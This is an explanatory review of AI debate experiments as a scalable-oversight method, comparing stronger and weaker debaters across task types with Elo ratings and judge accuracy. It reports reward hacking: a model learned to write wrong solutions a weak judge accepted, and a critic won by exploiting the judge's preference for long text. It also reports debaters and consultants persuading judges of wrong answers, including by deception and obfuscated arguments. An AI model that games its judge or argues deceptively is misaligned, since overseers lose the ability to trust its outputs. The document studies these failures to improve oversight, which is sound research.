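# How task type affects performance gaps between stronger and weaker AI debaters

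## Debate experiments and the types of question they use

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea in response to a problem called scalable oversight. Training a language model usually depends on someone telling its good outputs from its bad ones, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable than the checker.

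Irving and colleagues rest their case on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In their example, asked where to go on holiday, Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that he or she can assess, rather than survey everything relevant to the choice. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect players, a judge who can perform only quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and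 colleagues offer this as an analogy and treat the claim about lying as an empirical matter. One reason to doubt the claim is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises the problem as one in which the debater on the wrong side can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no concise reply to it.

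The strength of the debaters matters because Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. A model would argue against copies of itself and earn a reward whenever the judge sided with it, which would make it better at winning by honest or dishonest means. If skill in argument helps the side with the truth more than the side without it, the judge's verdicts become more accurate as the debaters improve, so the judge can still supervise them. If skill helps both sides equally, further training doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, and if it helps the side without the truth more, training makes them less accurate.

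In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. But in early runs with no limit on the length of the critic's text, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text.

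Most debate experiments use existing models of different strengths, without training them further, and measure how well the judge does with each. The debater gap is the difference in measured performance between a stronger debater and a weaker one. Researchers express it either in Elo points, the units of a rating system borrowed from chess, or in judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.

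### One debate, from question to verdict

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, reproduces the opening of an anatomy debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debaters, Alice and Bob, are both copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experimenters give them an article on the subject and withhold it from the judge. They also assign the two possible answers, "true" to Alice and "false" to Bob, so one debater is always arguing for the wrong answer.

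Each debater writes private notes and then an argument of at most 150 words. In the first round they write at the same time. Alice cites the article's statement that the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct join to form the common bile duct, and concludes that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing. Bob cites the same statement and concludes that the ducts are separate structures. A program checks whether each quotation exactly matches the article. Alice has replaced some words with dots, so her quotation appears in the transcript as unverified. The judge has instructions not to trust unverified passages.

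A debate normally runs for three rounds. The experimenters prompt each debater to list and criticise the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round, and to answer criticism of its own argument in the third. The judge then reads the transcript, without the private notes, and chooses one of the two answers. The experimenters compare this verdict with the answer key.

Other experiments vary the details of this design. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues showed each debate to the judge twice, with the order of the debaters swapped, because language model judges tend to favour one place in the order. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues mostly used human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to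 end the debate.

Researchers measure what debate adds by comparing it with two baselines. In direct answering, the harder baseline to beat, the judge gets the question and the two answers without help from any other model. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. Raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones end up rewarding whatever sounds true. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant so often has to argue for a wrong answer.

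### Extractive, closed and multimodal tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions and sorted them by what the participants can see.

An extractive task has a source text that the debaters can read and quote but the judge cannot see. The question about bile ducts is an example from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. Much of the earlier work used science-fiction stories, several thousand words long, from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. One debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments is about how a narrator named Corrigan regards Ildwar Gorb, a visitor who claims to come from another planet. A debater arguing that Corrigan distrusts him can quote the line "I wasn't buying it". Michael and colleagues chose fiction because the judge can't answer such questions from general knowledge. In 91% of their debates, the judge initially gave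 each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Hiding the source text withholds less from the judge in BoolQ, since a model may already know some anatomy.

In a closed task there is no source text, and the judge gets the same information as the debaters. One example, from the TruthfulQA question set, is how many years ago an AI first beat a professional at the board game Go. In the version that Kenton and colleagues print, the judge has to choose between a victory in 1996 and one in 2016. The debaters may have learned more about the history of computer Go than the judge, but they have no document to quote.

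Multimodal tasks add an image, which the judge also sees. The only dataset of this type is MMMU, which contains college-level questions. A question might show a circuit diagram and ask which of two values is the current through one of the resistors.

| Question set | Type | What the questions are like | Where the two answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Extractive | Comprehension of long stories | The correct option and the most tempting wrong one |
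| BoolQ | Extractive | Yes/no questions on short Wikipedia articles | True and false |
| GPQA with explanation | Extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics; the debaters also read an expert's explanation of the correct answer | The correct option and a random wrong one |
| GPQA | Closed | The same material, without the explanation | The correct option and a random wrong one |
| MMLU | Closed | High-school and college questions on many subjects | The correct option and a random wrong one |
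| GSM8K | Closed | Grade-school mathematics problems | Two computer programs, only one of which gives the right result |
| PrOntoQA | Closed | Artificial logic problems, such as whether Fae, a cat, is herbivorous | A correct chain of reasoning and a copy with its statements negated |
| TruthfulQA | Closed | Questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods | The correct option and a random wrong one |
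| MMMU | Multimodal | College-level questions with images | The correct option and a random wrong one |

The table includes two versions of GPQA, which are unusually helpful for comparing task types because they share their subject matter. QuALITY and GSM8K differ in subject, difficulty, length and much else besides what the judge can see. The GPQA comparison is still imperfect because the expert's explanation gives the debaters information the judge can't see and also tells them which answer is right and why. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task much simpler.

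### "Closed" does not mean "closed-ended"

A "closed" task here is one with no source text apart from the question. PrOntoQA counts as closed even though its questions include a list of premises, because the premises are part of the question and the judge reads them too. The label is separate from "closed-ended", the term used in surveys and exams for questions with a fixed list of answers. Every set in the table is closed-ended, including QuALITY. Where the original questions had four options, the experimenters kept the correct one and one wrong one, so a judge who guesses at random will be right about half the time on any of these tasks.

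Kenton and colleagues use "open debate" for debates in which one debater picks which of the two fixed answers to defend, so despite the name, the format isn't open-ended. Later work does use formats without fixed answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), for example, one model writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues caution that their account of when debate helps does not carry over cleanly to debates with two assigned sides.

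### What the debaters have over the judge

Debaters can have an advantage over a judge through access to a hidden text or through greater capability. Khan and colleagues use the term information asymmetry when the debaters have access to material that the judge lacks. In their example, GPT-4-Turbo fills every role, but the judge cannot see the story. Under capability asymmetry, the debaters are better models than the judge, as when GPT-4-Turbo argues before GPT-3.5-Turbo. In a symmetric set-up, the same model fills every role and sees the same material, so the debaters have neither advantage.

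The task determines only whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Whether they are also more capable than the judge depends on which models the experimenters assign to each role. Gemini 1.5 Pro debaters arguing before Gemma 7B, the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues used, have both advantages on QuALITY but only greater capability on MMLU. If Gemini 1.5 Pro is also the judge, the MMLU debate becomes symmetric. Khan and colleagues' list omits the case where the judge is more capable than the debaters. This case would make little sense as a method of supervision, but it occurs when an experiment puts weak and strong debaters before the same strong judge.

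Researchers disagree about how well hiding a text from the judge simulates the superiority of future AI systems. Khan and colleagues recommended it partly because it allows the best available model to serve as judge, and they had found weaker judges prone to being misled by trivial aspects of an argument. Kenton and colleagues consider the restriction artificial and expect the gap between people and superhuman systems to extend to mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry" because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a sophisticated falsehood. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accordingly gave their debaters no private text. They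 had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with lay people and less capable models as judges.

The critics are right that having read a withheld story is different from reasoning better than an opponent, but judges outside these experiments may also not see all the relevant material. Irving and colleagues had already considered questions about things too large for a judge to take in, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, where the debaters would reveal small pieces as they argued. In their first experiment, the judge, a simple image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from the four or six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. A person who has to approve a coding agent's work without time to read the full record of what it did is in much the same position.

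A debater gap measured on one type of task may not hold on another. Suppose a strong model regularly beats a weak one when they argue about a story the judge has never read, and its debates lead the judge to the correct answer more often. The gap between the same two models might be just as large on a physics question that the judge can read and think about unaided, or it might be smaller. A smaller gap on one type of task than on another, with the same debaters and judge, is called compression. It could occur because the judge already knows the answer or fails to recognise the better argument, or because the question leaves a strong debater little to say that a weak one would miss.

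## How Elo ratings and judge accuracy measure debaters

Researchers measure the gap between debaters using Elo ratings and judge accuracy. Elo ratings are based on how often each debater persuades the judge in cross-play, where two different debaters argue against each other. Judge accuracy is how often the judge reaches the correct answer in self-play, where two copies of the same debater argue against each other. Khan and colleagues defined both measures for debates about QuALITY stories, and Kenton and colleagues adapted them to a wider range of tasks.

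### Win rates from cross-play debates

A debater in these experiments is a language model together with any method used to strengthen its arguments. Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters out of four models. Some used best-of-N, which means sampling N arguments and keeping the one that a model rates most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 thus counts as a different debater from GPT-4-Turbo writing only one argument. Other debaters revised their arguments after reading criticism from another model, and a few used both methods.

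A debater's win rate against an opponent is the share of their debates in which the judge picks the answer it is defending. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues ran each question twice, with the debaters swapping answers, and averaged the two win rates. A debater that wins 70% of its debates when defending one set of answers and 40% when defending the opposite set averages 55%, so it is slightly more persuasive than its opponent. Most of the difference between 70% and 40% comes from the answers. Swapping answers is separate from changing the order in which the judge reads the two debaters.

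Having the last word can also be an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025), four models debated each other in turns, and the judge clearly favoured the debater who spoke second in five of the six pairings. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. avoid this problem in their ratings because their debaters write each round at the same time.

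Twenty debaters can form 190 different pairs. To save money, Khan and colleagues ran only 40 matches, over four rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs competitors with similar scores so far and never repeats a pairing. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers the second time, for a total of more than 23,000 debates.

### From win rates to ratings

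A win rate describes a pair of debaters. To get one number for each debater, the Elo system assumes that every debater has a single level of skill and that the difference in skill between two debaters determines how often each of them wins. If their ratings are $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Two debaters with equal ratings should each win half the time. With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1 and the higher-rated debater's expected win rate is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is ten wins for every loss. With an 800-point lead, it is a hundred wins for every loss.

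Khan and colleagues report Elo ratings of 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, 79 for Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. GPT-4-Turbo leads Claude 2.1 by 62 points, so its expected win rate against Claude 2.1 is 1/(1 + 10^(−62/400)), or about 59%. By the same formula, GPT-4-Turbo's 201-point lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo gives about 76%, and Claude 2.1's 139-point lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo gives about 69%.

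Expected win rates depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every debater's rating would not change them. Khan and colleagues set the zero point at Claude 2.1 without best-of-N or criticism, so a debater rated −60 is a little less persuasive than that baseline.

These three debaters never debated each other in the tournament, so their expected win rates are inferred from chains of other matches. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the top-rated of the three won 53.5% of its debates against Claude 2.1 with best-of-16, which won 55.6% against Claude 2.1 with best-of-4. Inverting the Elo formula converts a win rate $w$ into a lead of $400 \log_{10}(w/(1-w))$ points, so these results correspond to leads of about 24 and 39 points. Their sum, 63, is close to the 62-point gap in the published ratings, which pool the verdicts of three judges.

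The Elo gap calculated by adding gaps through a shared opponent can differ from the gap in direct debates. In the tournament, three versions of Claude 2.1 all debated each other. The best-of-4 version won 58.7% of its debates against a version that revised its arguments after criticism, a lead of 61 Elo points. The revising version won 54.4% against the plain model, a lead of 31 points. These leads add up to 92 points for best-of-4 over the plain model, but it won only 59.9% of their direct debates, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points.

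No set of ratings can match all three results exactly, so Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimise the sum of the squared differences between each pair's expected and observed win rates. For these three results alone, this method gives leads of about 54, 23 and 77 points. Khan and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, a different rating system. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.99 with the Elo ratings and put the debaters in the same order.

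### Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers

The ratings so far are aggregate Elo, which covers all of a debater's cross-play debates, whichever answer it had to defend. A debater could earn a high aggregate rating by arguing well for correct answers, for incorrect ones or for both. To tell these apart, researchers treat each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the incorrect answer. Each of these players gets its own rating, $E^C$ or $E^I$. When debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

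$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2^I - E_1^C)/400}}$$

The correct-answer advantage is a debater's rating when arguing for the correct answer minus its rating when arguing for an incorrect answer. If it is positive, the debater is more persuasive when it argues for the correct one.

### Why researchers measure accuracy in self-play

In cross-play, the judge's accuracy depends partly on which debater has the correct answer. The judge will usually get the question right if a strong debater defends the correct answer against a weak one, and less often if the weak debater defends it. In self-play, copies of the same model argue both sides, so the debaters are equally skilled and the judge can't favour one side because it likes a particular model's style. Self-play also resembles the training method that Irving and colleagues had in mind.

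When both sides are equally skilled, the judge's accuracy should depend on the correct-answer advantage. In self-play, a debater's "correct" version meets its "incorrect" version, so the same formula gives the expected accuracy. An advantage of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and one of 200 points to 76%. The debater's aggregate rating does not affect the expected accuracy. The following ratings are invented to illustrate this.

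| Hypothetical debater | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Correct-answer advantage | Expected judge accuracy in self-play | Expected win rate against the weak debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% | 50% |
| Strong, equally improved on both sides | 250 | 150 | 100 | 64% | 74% |
| Strong, improved more on the correct side | 300 | 100 | 200 | 76% | 73% |

Both strong debaters beat the weak one about three times in four, so their aggregate Elo ratings would be similar. But only the debater that improved more on the correct side makes the judge more accurate. A large Elo gap between debaters can therefore exist without any gap in judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues saw something like this when they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a choice of four arguments instead of one. Its Elo seemed to rise, but judge accuracy did not increase significantly.

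The two measures also diverge when accuracy is high. An extra 100 Elo points of correct-answer advantage raises expected accuracy from 50% to 64%, but only from 90% to 94%. A smaller accuracy gap on easy questions may therefore reflect the same Elo difference between the debaters.

Judge accuracy still has to be measured directly, even when expected accuracy is known. Khan and colleagues measured it in separate self-play debates on 400 questions that had not appeared in the tournament, so a match between their Elo ratings and judge accuracy can't come from using the same verdicts for both.

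### Which measures need an answer key

Aggregate Elo requires only the judge's verdicts, whether or not they are correct. Judge accuracy and the separate correct and incorrect ratings also require an answer key. Khan and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't need a key because debate is meant for questions that people can't reliably answer themselves. If higher Elo goes with higher accuracy on questions with known answers, developers would have some reason to train for Elo on questions whose answers are unknown.

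Elo ratings can compare debaters even when the questions have no answer key. The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Every pair of models debated every question, with each model arguing both positions. OpenAI's o3 was rated at about 111 points and Claude Sonnet 4 at about 13, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were below zero. Judge accuracy could not be measured without an answer key, but the researchers had recorded which position each model favoured before the debates, so they could rate it separately for arguing for and against that position. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for the position they favoured.

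### Two designs with different scales

Most of the evidence about debater gaps comes from two designs that look alike in print but differ in almost every detail.

| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 20, made from four models | 5, made from four models |
| Pairings | Swiss tournament of 40 matches | 512 randomly sampled pairings |
| Questions | 291 on QuALITY stories | An equal number from each question set |
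| What the judge reads | Three rounds | Opening arguments only |
| Main judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Divisor in the formula | 400 | 500 |
| Method of fitting | Squared error | Log-likelihood |
| Bootstrap samples for the error bars | 1,000 | 500 |

Kenton and colleagues had far fewer debates, so they fitted the ratings by log-likelihood, choosing the ratings that made the observed verdicts most probable. This method penalizes overconfident predictions much more heavily than squared error does. If the ratings imply a 99% win rate for a debater that actually wins 90% of the time, squared error treats this the same as predicting 59% for a debater that wins 50%, since both predictions are off by nine percentage points. Log-likelihood penalizes the first error about nine times as much as the second.

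Both teams estimated their uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew random samples from their data, with some results repeated and others left out, and refitted the ratings to each sample. The spread of the resulting ratings gives the error bars.

Kenton and colleagues rate debaters only on their opening arguments, which each debater writes before seeing the other's text. The ratings therefore leave out any skill at finding flaws in an opponent's argument or answering criticism. This restriction applies to all their tasks, but it could still distort a comparison between task types if rebuttal matters more on, say, mathematics problems than on stories.

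The different divisors mean that a point is worth less on the scale that Kenton and colleagues use. A gap corresponds to the same win rate on both scales when

$$\frac{\text{gap on the 400 scale}}{400} = \frac{\text{gap on the 500 scale}}{500}$$

so 100 points in their study equal 80 points in the study by Khan and colleagues. Both correspond to a win rate of about 61%. A reader who took the 100 points to be on the usual chess scale would expect 64%. In the other direction, the gaps of 62 and 201 points between Khan and colleagues' three debaters would be about 78 and 251 points on the 500 scale.

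Converting the points puts both studies' ratings in the same units, but the ratings still come from different judges, debaters and questions. Task type is therefore only one possible reason for a smaller gap in one study than in the other. Comparing task types within the study by Kenton and colleagues avoids most of these problems, because the divisor, debaters and judge stay the same.

### What a rating depends on

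A debater's Elo rating depends on the judge, the opponents and the questions. The judge alone can make a large difference. After GPT-4-Turbo had judged the debates in their tournament, Khan and colleagues gave the transcripts to two other judges. The table shows how the three judges ruled on one match, between a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its arguments and the plain GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 2.1's win rate | Equivalent lead in Elo points |
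|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 323 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.7% | 227 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.5% | 151 |

The gap more than doubles from the weakest judge to the strongest, even though the debaters and their arguments are identical in all three rows. In closer matches, the choice of judge can change who wins. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 42.3% of its debates against the plain Claude 2.1 when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, but 52.7% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

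Human judges' preferences seem to differ from those of model judges. Khan and colleagues showed human judges debates by Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60) and got very similar results for the two. With model judges, the gap between these debaters was more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

A high rating may also reflect a judge's weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that debaters gained Elo just by writing longer arguments, which is one reason for the strict word limits in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues found that their Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 a lower rating than its general abilities would suggest. They suspect that models prefer text by other models from the same family, although Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of this preference in their tournament.

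A judge's prior opinion narrows the Elo gaps between debaters. If a judge has already made up its mind about every question and ignores the debate, two debaters who argue each question twice, swapping answers, will each win once per question. Both then have a 50% win rate and the Elo gap is zero, however different their abilities are. Real judges can come fairly close to this. In the simultaneous debates of the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters and assignments, and on average chose the same position in 84.5% of those rulings.

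An Elo rating measures a debater only relative to its opponents and the questions debated. A debater rated 100 on extractive tasks and 50 on closed tasks is not necessarily worse at closed tasks, because the two ratings may have different zero points. Compression appears in Elo ratings only as a smaller gap between two debaters. If the gap is smaller on closed tasks, the weaker debater wins a larger share of its debates against the stronger one there.

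### How conceding raises accuracy

A debater assigned the incorrect answer sometimes concedes that the other side is right. Models trained to be honest are prone to this, even when explicitly told not to concede. Conceding raises judge accuracy even though neither debater has argued any better. A debater that always conceded when it was wrong would give the judge an accuracy of 100%. Khan and colleagues point out that this would be useless in practice, because a model that doesn't know the correct answer can't tell when to concede.

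In the table of invented ratings, the judge has an accuracy of 64% in the weak debater's self-play debates. If the debater conceded in 30% of the debates in which it has the incorrect answer, and the judge always accepted the concession, the judge's accuracy would rise to about 75%. The judge would get those 30% right, along with 64% of the rest. But the debater would be less persuasive. Against an otherwise identical opponent that never concedes, it would still win 64% of its debates with the correct answer but only 25% with the incorrect one. Its average win rate would fall to about 45%, which would put it 38 Elo points behind.

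The correct-answer advantage does not prevent this error. Conceding lowers a debater's rating when arguing for incorrect answers but doesn't change its rating when arguing for correct ones, so the advantage grows. Of the two measures, only aggregate Elo changes as it should, by falling.

Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater with the incorrect answer its own prompt, with advice on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because the debater revealed that it was defending the incorrect answer. They settled on the same prompt for both sides and recommend choosing between prompts by Elo rather than by accuracy.

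Concessions can also hide a gap between debaters. If the weak debater concedes as often as in this example, judge accuracy is 75% with the weak debater and 76% with the strong debater that improved more on the correct side. Yet the gap between them in aggregate Elo has grown.

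## Stronger debaters on questions about a text the judge cannot see

Most of the evidence that stronger debaters clearly outperform weaker ones comes from QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories. As Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael recount in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the earliest experiments on it were run in 2022 by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, who had people debate for one or two turns. The judges had a short time with the story, and the debates didn't make them more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used longer, interactive debates and hid the story completely. Debate then helped the judges when the debaters were people, but not when they were GPT-4. This suggested that debate about a hidden story needs debaters above a certain level of skill, although people and GPT-4 differ in other ways too.

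### The tournament of 2024

Khan and colleagues were the first to compare many model debaters on these questions. Their 20 debaters were seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and one of Claude 1.3. Much stronger models have since replaced all four. GPT-4-Turbo was the main judge.

These questions left a lot of room for debaters to make a difference, because the judge had to learn almost everything about the story from the debaters. The researchers kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half of those given 45 seconds to skim the story did. The GPT-4-Turbo judge answered 48% of the questions correctly without a debate, about the same as guessing, and 92.5% when it could read the whole story.

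Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with a higher aggregate Elo. When Khan and colleagues ran self-play debates on a separate set of questions, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters, reaching about 76% accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16. Added skill therefore helped the correct side more than the incorrect one on these questions.

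The underlying model affected Elo more than any method of strengthening it. Best-of-N helped more than revision after criticism, but GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond 16 samples. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations matched the story, while Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo invented more of theirs. Elo on QuALITY therefore partly measures the ability to find and copy the right passage, which debaters can't use on a closed task.

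There are two reasons to be cautious about the link between Elo and accuracy. First, GPT-4-Turbo was both the main judge and the model that picked the most persuasive argument in best-of-N, so the stronger debaters' arguments were chosen to suit that judge. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Base pick the arguments instead, judge accuracy fell and its link with debater skill weakened, although the upward trend still appeared with a different judge. Second, Arnesen and colleagues think it is unclear whether accuracy keeps rising with skill among debaters at the level of GPT-4. If it doesn't, the trend rests mostly on the difference between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker models, and is weaker evidence about what happens when a good debater improves.

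### More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate

Khan and colleagues strengthened consultants in the same way as debaters but found the opposite trend, with the judge becoming less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16, the model judge was right in only 54% of consultancies. Picking the most persuasive of several arguments helped a consultant more when it had the incorrect answer. The researchers suggest that existing training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending incorrect ones, including by deception.

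Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge was too easy to persuade in consultancy, where it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, which presents both studies, makes the same objection. A consultant has the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right exactly half the time. One who agrees 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, even if every disagreement is justified. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore follows from the judge's growing agreement, whatever the quality of the arguments. The objection doesn't apply to the debate results, because a judge can't agree with both sides of a debate. But it does mean that debate looks better in comparison with consultancy than it would with a more sceptical judge.

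### Human judges saw no difference between two unequal debaters

Khan and colleagues also hired people to judge debates, keeping 21 of 30 recruits after a trial period. In the main test of 47 questions, these judges were right in 88% of debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, compared with 60% when people answered without a transcript. The human judges were more accurate than the model judges with every method.

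The human judges' mistakes suggest that better debaters could have raised accuracy further. The researchers read every case in which a judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had used evidence badly, often by missing a passage that would have settled the question. In only 25% had the judge misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. A wrong verdict could have more than one cause.

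In January 2024, the team ran a smaller test with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, and collected 519 judgements on 32 questions. Human judges were less accurate with either debater than in any of the earlier experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. Each experiment used different questions, so their difficulty may account for some of the drop. But accuracy fell below the range seen across several separate batches of questions, which supports the idea that human judges, too, are less accurate with weaker debaters.

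Surprisingly, the two weaker debaters did about equally well with human judges, although model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models are persuaded by different things.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test is too small to establish it. The 519 judgements covered two debaters, each in both debate and consultancy. If the split was even, each combination had about 130 judgements, so a difference of several percentage points in accuracy could easily go unnoticed. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of persuasiveness. Claude 2.1 might have been better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at defending both correct and incorrect answers, which could leave accuracy unchanged. The consultancies are some evidence against this explanation because they show more directly whether a model can persuade the judge, and both models were much less persuasive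 than GPT-4-Turbo there too.

A difference between human and model judges would also affect comparisons between tasks. If the gap between two debaters is smaller on mathematics than on stories when models judge, it won't necessarily be smaller when people judge.

### Training debaters to win

Training changes the model itself, which is closer to what Irving and colleagues had in mind than using best-of-N to select among arguments the model can already write. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt, in which Ansh Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2 by reinforcement learning on QuALITY, with the passage hidden from the judge. Each debate had a single round, and neither debater saw the other's argument, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The model argued for both answers. Training then reinforced the argument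 for the answer the judge preferred and discouraged the other, by an amount that depended on how strong the preference was.

The debater's Elo rose with training, and best-of-N raised it further. In a second version of the experiment, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge to predict the correct answer, which raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. These figures pool debaters of every strength, so they show the effect of training the judge. When Radhakrishnan compared self-play debates at different levels of debater Elo, he found no strong relationship between Elo and judge accuracy. He thought this was probably because the models had limited abilities.

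On this hidden-text task, the debaters differed clearly in Elo, but judge accuracy differed little or not at all. One possible reason is that the judge had less to learn from the debates than in the tournament by Khan and colleagues, since a judge in Radhakrishnan's experiment could already answer about 67% of the questions correctly without seeing any arguments. A small effect would also have been hard to detect, because with 500 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error of each measurement is about two percentage points.

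Arnesen and colleagues did find an effect the following year, with a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They first trained it on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4 models. They then improved it with a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that takes pairs of texts and makes the model more likely to write the better one. The pairs came from debates against itself:

1. The model wrote two alternative opening speeches for the same answer.
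2. It continued the debate from each opening, again writing two alternatives for its second speech. This produced four complete debates.
3. The judge gave its confidence in the model's answer at the end of each debate.
4. Each second speech received the judge's confidence in its own debate as a score, and each opening received the average over the two debates that followed from it.
5. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech in each pair, with larger differences in score counting for more.

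None of these steps gives the debater the correct answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts. They wanted to make its confidence realistic and fix its tendency to agree with consultants. It had agreed with them 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade.

The model's win rate against other versions of itself, estimated from the ratings, rose from 31% before the preference training to 67% afterwards. In direct debates, the final version beat the starting version 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy in self-play, tested on 433 questions, rose by four percentage points. The increase was statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁶) and appeared both on questions where the starting model favoured the correct answer and on those where it favoured the wrong one.

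A four-point rise in accuracy is small for such a large change in win rate. On the usual Elo scale, an 82.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 269 points. At the accuracy these debates reached, around 77%, a four-point rise adds only about 40 Elo points to the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. The two Elo figures aren't strictly comparable, because Arnesen and colleagues count wins in a way that magnifies small differences. The debaters argue each question twice, swapping answers, and the one with the higher total judge confidence wins. Suppose one answer is much easier to defend, and the judge gives the stronger debater 82% when it has that answer and 22% when it has the other. Its average is 52%, so it wins the question. Under the method of Khan and colleagues, each debater would win once, for a draw. Even so, much of what the model learned probably made it more convincing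 whether its answer was right or wrong.

### Stronger baselines than a single consultant

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy to find out why debate helps. The percentages are averages over models from different stages of training.

| Method | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Arguments for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Arguments for each answer, in two separate consultancies whose results are averaged | 72% |
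| Double consultancy | Arguments for both answers together, by consultants who never see each other's text | 75% |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers, by debaters who have read each other's opening speech | 77% |

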